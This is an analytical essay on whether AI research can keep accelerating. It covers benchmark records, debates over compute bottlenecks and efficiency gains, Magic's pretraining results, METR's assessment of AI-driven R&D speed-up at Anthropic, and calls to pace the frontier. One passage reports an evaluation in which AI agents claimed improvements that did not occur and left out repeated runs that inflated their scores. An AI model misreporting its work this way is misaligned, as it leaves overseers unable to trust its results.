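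The early evidence slightly favours thezvi. OpenAI had outside experts compare o3 with o1 on difficult real-world tasks, and they found that o3 made 20% fewer major errors, with especially good results in programming, business consulting and creative ideas. That improvement is useful but much smaller than the jump in maths. In Patel's discussion, Millidge said that researchers already see RL generalise in practice. Schulman was more cautious, saying that people are still held back by the areas where models have poor judgement or can't check their own work. He also said that RL reduces variety, so that models reuse the same themes and character names in stories. Rewarding correct answers does little to preserve several good ways of writing a story.

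### The benchmark record

The scores have risen enormously since o3. FrontierMath is a set of very hard maths problems that the research group Epoch AI launched in November 2024, when no model could solve more than 2% of them. OpenAI reported 25% for o3 the following month. By September 2026 the best score was 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's review of AI forecasts that October. Todd had predicted 32% by the end of the year, and he had been more optimistic than most. On ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored 3%. In November 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

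This record supports roon's general optimism and counts against the view that reasoning models would stall soon after o3. It doesn't show that Ord was wrong about RL, because the newer models were built on better base models as well as given more RL. Ord was writing when pretraining seemed to have stalled, and OpenAI's loss figures show that it began improving quickly a few months later. The newer models may also have used more compute on each answer, been trained on more problems like those in the tests, or become better at reading large grids.

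There is also not always a correct way to divide the credit between pretraining and RL. Suppose an older model scores 40% and a newer base model with the same RL scores 50%. Ten times the RL adds 5 points to the older model but 8 to the newer one, as the joint scaling law would predict. The newer model with more RL then scores 58%, 18 points above the older model's original score. Better pretraining alone would have added 10 of those points and more RL alone would have added 5, while the other 3 needed both. Synthetic reasoning data makes the credit even harder to divide, because an earlier model trained by RL may have written it.

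## How much improvement is left in deep learning

Base models and reinforcement learning have both improved quickly since o3, but loss curves and benchmark scores don't show how long this can go on. Roon thinks a lot of improvement is left, and that much of it could come from better methods without more computers. He said so in a few posts in June 2026, during an argument about whether AI companies should agree to pause.

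### The exchange of June 2026

On 7 June, roon welcomed growing support for a mutual, conditional pause "on the eve of RSI" (recursive self-improvement). Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, which builds training tasks for AI models, replied that RSI was an overrated risk because bottlenecks in data and compute would hold it back. Roon answered that 1,000-fold efficiency gains remained. If so, a chip shortage would matter much less, because labs could do far more with the chips they had.

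Ege Erdil, another Mechanize founder, called this vague. He argued that today's methods can be far from their limit even though extra thinking alone can't close the gap. A lab may be sure that much better methods exist but still need a long series of experiments to find them.

Two days later, roon took a different view, writing that some researchers make 10,000 times more progress than others on the same compute, so today's pace does not necessarily predict the speed of recursive self-improvement (RSI). The AI researcher Rohan Pandey replied that new ideas still need costly tests at scale.

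Roon's figure of 1,000 refers to how much more efficient the methods could become, and his figure of 10,000 refers to the spread between researchers working today. He gave no derivation for either. Neither figure implies the other, because researchers could differ enormously even in a field where little is left to discover.

Erdil's complaint about vagueness is fair, because Roon did not say whether the 1,000-fold gain applied to pretraining, to RL or to everything together, or how long people or machines would need to find it. A gain that takes 20 years to find is no reason for a pause now. The value of a 1,000-fold gain also depends on the scaling law. With the illustrative exponent of 0.05, about 71% of the removable error would remain, and with 0.1 about half. The same gain would cut the cost of a $10 billion training run to $10 million.

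### Thinking and experiments

A small calculation, which is not the debaters' own, shows what Erdil and roon disagree about. Let E be research effort and K the compute available for experiments, with both starting at 1. Suppose that AI raises research effort 1,000-fold while K stays fixed. There are many ways to combine the two inputs into research output Y, and these are two simple ones:

Y = √(E × K)

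Y = 2EK / (E + K)

The second formula is the harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the smaller of two numbers.

| Research effort | Output, square root | Output, harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 1.998 |

With the square root, output rises about 32-fold, because more thinking can partly make up for a lack of experiments, for example by choosing them better. With the harmonic mean, output can never more than double, however many AI researchers a lab runs. Neither formula includes how much improvement is left, so the lab would find improvements no faster if a million-fold gain were possible than if only a 1,000-fold gain were.

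Roon could reasonably reply, though he did not in these posts, that an efficiency gain also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a new method needs a tenth of the compute, the same chips can run ten times as many tests, which raises K from 1 to 10 and the ceiling in the second formula from 2 to 20. Each gain could then help labs find more gains without new chips. Pandey's objection limits this effect, because each test will need more compute again if labs keep enlarging their models and have to test ideas on models close to full size.

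Nobody has established which formula is closer to the truth. In a July 2026 note, two researchers at METR (2026) discussed a paper on the economics of self-improvement that they had written with seven economists. They listed ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data, training compute and experiments, but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They also could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They said the most uncertain link in their model is how much a more capable AI speeds up the discovery of better methods, which is also what Roon and Erdil are arguing about.

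### What a 10,000-fold spread would mean

The argument in roon's 9 June post is the more interesting of the two because it addresses the bottleneck directly. If two people have the same chips and one gets 10,000 times as far, chips can't be the only limit on progress. Such a gap between researchers would also explain why today's pace could be a poor guide to future progress. AI that works like an average researcher might add little, but a slightly later model that works like one of the best might add a great deal.

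A large spread can also come from luck. If 10,000 equally skilled researchers each test one idea, and each idea has a one in 10,000 chance of working, on average one researcher will succeed and will seem to have made all the progress. A more intelligent AI could not reproduce this success by thinking harder. It would have to run the 10,000 tests, which takes compute. So the argument works only to the extent that the spread comes from judgement, such as knowing which ideas to drop before testing them. Some of the spread surely does, but we can't tell how much from a record of who succeeded.

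Tests that need little compute would help in either case, and researchers do try ideas on small models first. But Pandey argues that small tests can mislead. Khatri and colleagues saw this in RL, where some methods that looked better early on levelled off at lower performance.

### A fiftyfold gain in pretraining

The best public evidence that large gains remain came three months after the exchange. Magic, a company building AI for programming and automated AI research, reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading base model with public weights, using about one-fiftieth of the compute. The training run cost about $500,000. Magic then trained with ten times as much compute, for about $4 million, and got a lower loss than any public base model it tested. It estimates that reaching the same loss with DeepSeek's recipe would cost more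 than $100 million.

Magic measured loss per byte of text instead of per token, which avoids the tokenizer problem that may affect OpenAI's perplexity figures. It used text that it had kept out of training, such as private code and recent research papers. The multiple over DeepSeek's model varied a good deal with the text:

| Test material | Compute saved against DeepSeek V4 Pro Base |
|---|---|
| Private code | 48 times |
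| Research papers, all fields | 45 times |
| Mathematics papers | 21 times |
| Computer science papers | 120 times |
| Worked solutions to maths problems | 127 times |

Part of the gain therefore comes from choosing training data that suits programming and AI research, the areas Magic cares about most. A company that wanted a model to know about local news and sport would see a smaller gain.

The size of the gain also depends on which model Magic is compared with. Magic could not test the base models behind Claude, Gemini or GPT, because they aren't public. It cites evidence that two newer models, Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark, are 2.5 and 3.3 times as efficient as Kimi K2. On private code, Magic is 31 times as efficient as Kimi K2, so its lead over the newer two would be roughly 9 to 12 times if the figures are comparable. The leading labs may already have many of the same improvements,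 so nobody can work out how much is left by comparing Magic's figure of 50 with roon's 1,000.

Even so, a fiftyfold gap between two working recipes in the same year supports roon, because it makes a further large gain much easier to believe. Magic also found its recipe despite lacking the 100,000-chip clusters of the largest labs.

Magic's method fits roon's account less well. Magic made a few big bets at the start, but it credits the result to tens of changes in the model's design, the training procedure and the data, whose effects multiplied. For illustration, 30 changes that each improved efficiency by 14% would together improve it about 51-fold, and 53 would improve it more than 1,000-fold, though none would need to be a brilliant idea. Magic also found that many improvements to tiny models do nothing for big ones, which is almost exactly Pandey's objection.

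### The acceleration at Anthropic

Large gains can exist even if AI is not good at finding them. The most direct evidence on whether AI can find them comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR access to internal data over about 11 weeks, and METR interviewed roughly 15 employees. It concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, written for the Associated Press, that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

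The doubling estimate is very uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and only 1.4 times when METR included models from other labs. The tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration is harder to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. That reason suggests Anthropic has methods its rivals lack, as one would expect if researchers were still finding big efficiency gains.

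Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that anyone looking only at public models could see a single jump in 2026 and no lasting change of pace. The faster trend becomes visible when unreleased models are included. On the question Barnett raised, METR also saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

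Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would require. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The argument goes in steps:

1. A model's capability depends on training compute as well as on better methods. If compute grows at its usual rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra allows for two to three times.
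2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If output is the square root of their product, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which gives four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more labour still, perhaps ten times in all.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. In Cotra's simplest extrapolation, the speed-up compounds and leads to superintelligence within a year.

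Almost all of this depends on the square root in step 2. Under the harmonic mean, extra labour could at most have doubled the improvement in methods if experiment compute had stayed fixed. But experiment compute may well have grown. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but the compute spent on experiments is a separate budget. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has every reason to give them more chips to experiment with. It uses a model from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which output is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times experiment compute to the power 0.45. Allowing for extra chips in proportion to the extra productivity cuts AI's share of the acceleration to below half. This is an inference from incentives, so it doesn't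 overturn METR's estimate, but it does show that the doubling at Anthropic is not yet evidence against Erdil, because the company was free to buy more compute.

### Whether AI can find new methods itself

Speeding up human researchers is easier than replacing them. Epoch AI tested replacement directly in October 2026 (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). For comparison, it chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch gave two models that had never seen the SDPO paper 3,000 GPU-hours each, cut them off from the internet and asked for a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each agent's score was its improvement as a share of the improvement from SDPO.

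GPT-5.6 Sol initially appeared to reach 35%, but its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when the researchers compared results after similar amounts of time. Even the 15% seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although its write-up claimed that it did. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a useless method look better because the best of several runs benefits from chance. Sol's write-up left out the repeats, so a human would have to check every result.

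GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, two newer models, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still did not fully match it, so carrying out a known idea was also difficult. But this test covers only one invention, and it is demanding because SDPO is an idea that worked. Many human researchers with the same budget would probably have failed to match it too.

The result is compatible with METR's, because engineers can work much faster when AI writes their code and runs their experiments, even if it rarely has a good new idea. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from a separate group, tested agents on open-ended projects and found that they lacked creativity and judgement. In roon's picture, these models sit near the bottom of the 10,000-fold spread, so he would not extrapolate from them. But that makes his view hard to test in advance, since weak results today would be little evidence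 against it.

In July 2026, roon posted about models that post-train other models. Post-training looks like the part of AI research closest to being automated. It can cost much less than pretraining, and an agent can change the rewards or the data, run the training, check the score and try again. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a search of this kind found, within ten rounds, a post-training method that scored 69.4%, against 48.0% for the GRPO baseline. However, the models' ideas usually stopped improving early in the search. Using RL to train a model to propose better ideas improved its average proposal but not its best ones, because it settled on simple ideas. If progress depends on rare ideas, as roon believes, raising the average is less useful than improving the best proposals.

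Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, expects this sort of friction to keep progress closer to a straight line than to an explosion. He thinks agents will do well at improving a single score, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. Magic's tens of interacting changes show why that skill matters. In post-training, Lambert puts over 90% of the difficulty in the last 1–3% of performance, especially when the model must not get worse at other things. However, he wrote this in March, before the acceleration METR measured was public.

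### Rare ideas and the faith in scale

In his 2022 essay, Roon argued that data and general methods worked better than cleverness, and that models improved "like clockwork". Four years later he was saying that a few people make thousands of times more progress than their colleagues on the same compute. Both can be true, because the most valuable ideas in the field have mostly been ways to use more compute.

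The transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, is the best example. Earlier language networks read text one word after another, which left much of a chip idle during training. A transformer lets each token draw directly on all the tokens before it, and training can process every position in a passage at once. That made much larger models practical. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an RL method that OpenAI published in the same year, limits how much one update can change a model. If an attempt went well, making its actions more than 20% more likely than before typically doesn't improve the training objective any further. Training can then reuse each batch of attempts several times without destabilizing the model. The method works for robots and games as well as for language models, and GRPO keeps the same kind of limit.

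Neither idea encodes human knowledge of chess or grammar, so both fit "The Bitter Lesson". Only a few people were needed to think of them, and they became valuable because thousands of others could then apply compute to them. The gains from scale and from rare ideas multiply, like the two gains in the scaling formula.

Progress in deep learning can't be relied on to arrive on schedule. A company can plan a tenfold increase in compute, but it can't plan the discovery of an idea as important as the transformer. If much of the remaining progress depends on such ideas, it could arrive in jumps or fail to arrive for years, and a smooth curve fitted to past progress would be little help in predicting either. In 2024, Roon claimed that almost nothing needed to change course. His posts of June 2026 are more consistent with the weaker reading of that claim, that researchers would find the missing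 methods as they went along.

### Pacing the frontier

Roon concludes from all this that AI companies should be able to slow down together. By October 2026 his X profile included the line "we must pace the frontier". This echoes *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed by name or in a personal capacity since July. The signatories include Pachocki, Schulman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The similar wording is not evidence that roon signed it.

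The statement calls for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", on the grounds that no company or country wants to slow down alone. It does not call for an immediate pause. This position is close to the mutual, conditional pause roon welcomed in June, and very different from his March 2024 posts, in which he argued for pressing ahead.

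The size of the remaining gains affects which policies would work. If methods can become 1,000 times as efficient, a cap on the compute in a training run would become less effective over time, because a developer under the cap could eventually train a model that once needed 1,000 times as much. Governments would then have to monitor research as well as chips. If Erdil and Pandey are right that new methods depend on experiments that use a lot of compute, a sudden acceleration is less of a worry and easier to prevent. Tadepalli draws that conclusion from the Anthropic figures and favours rules that restrict the compute labs use for research.
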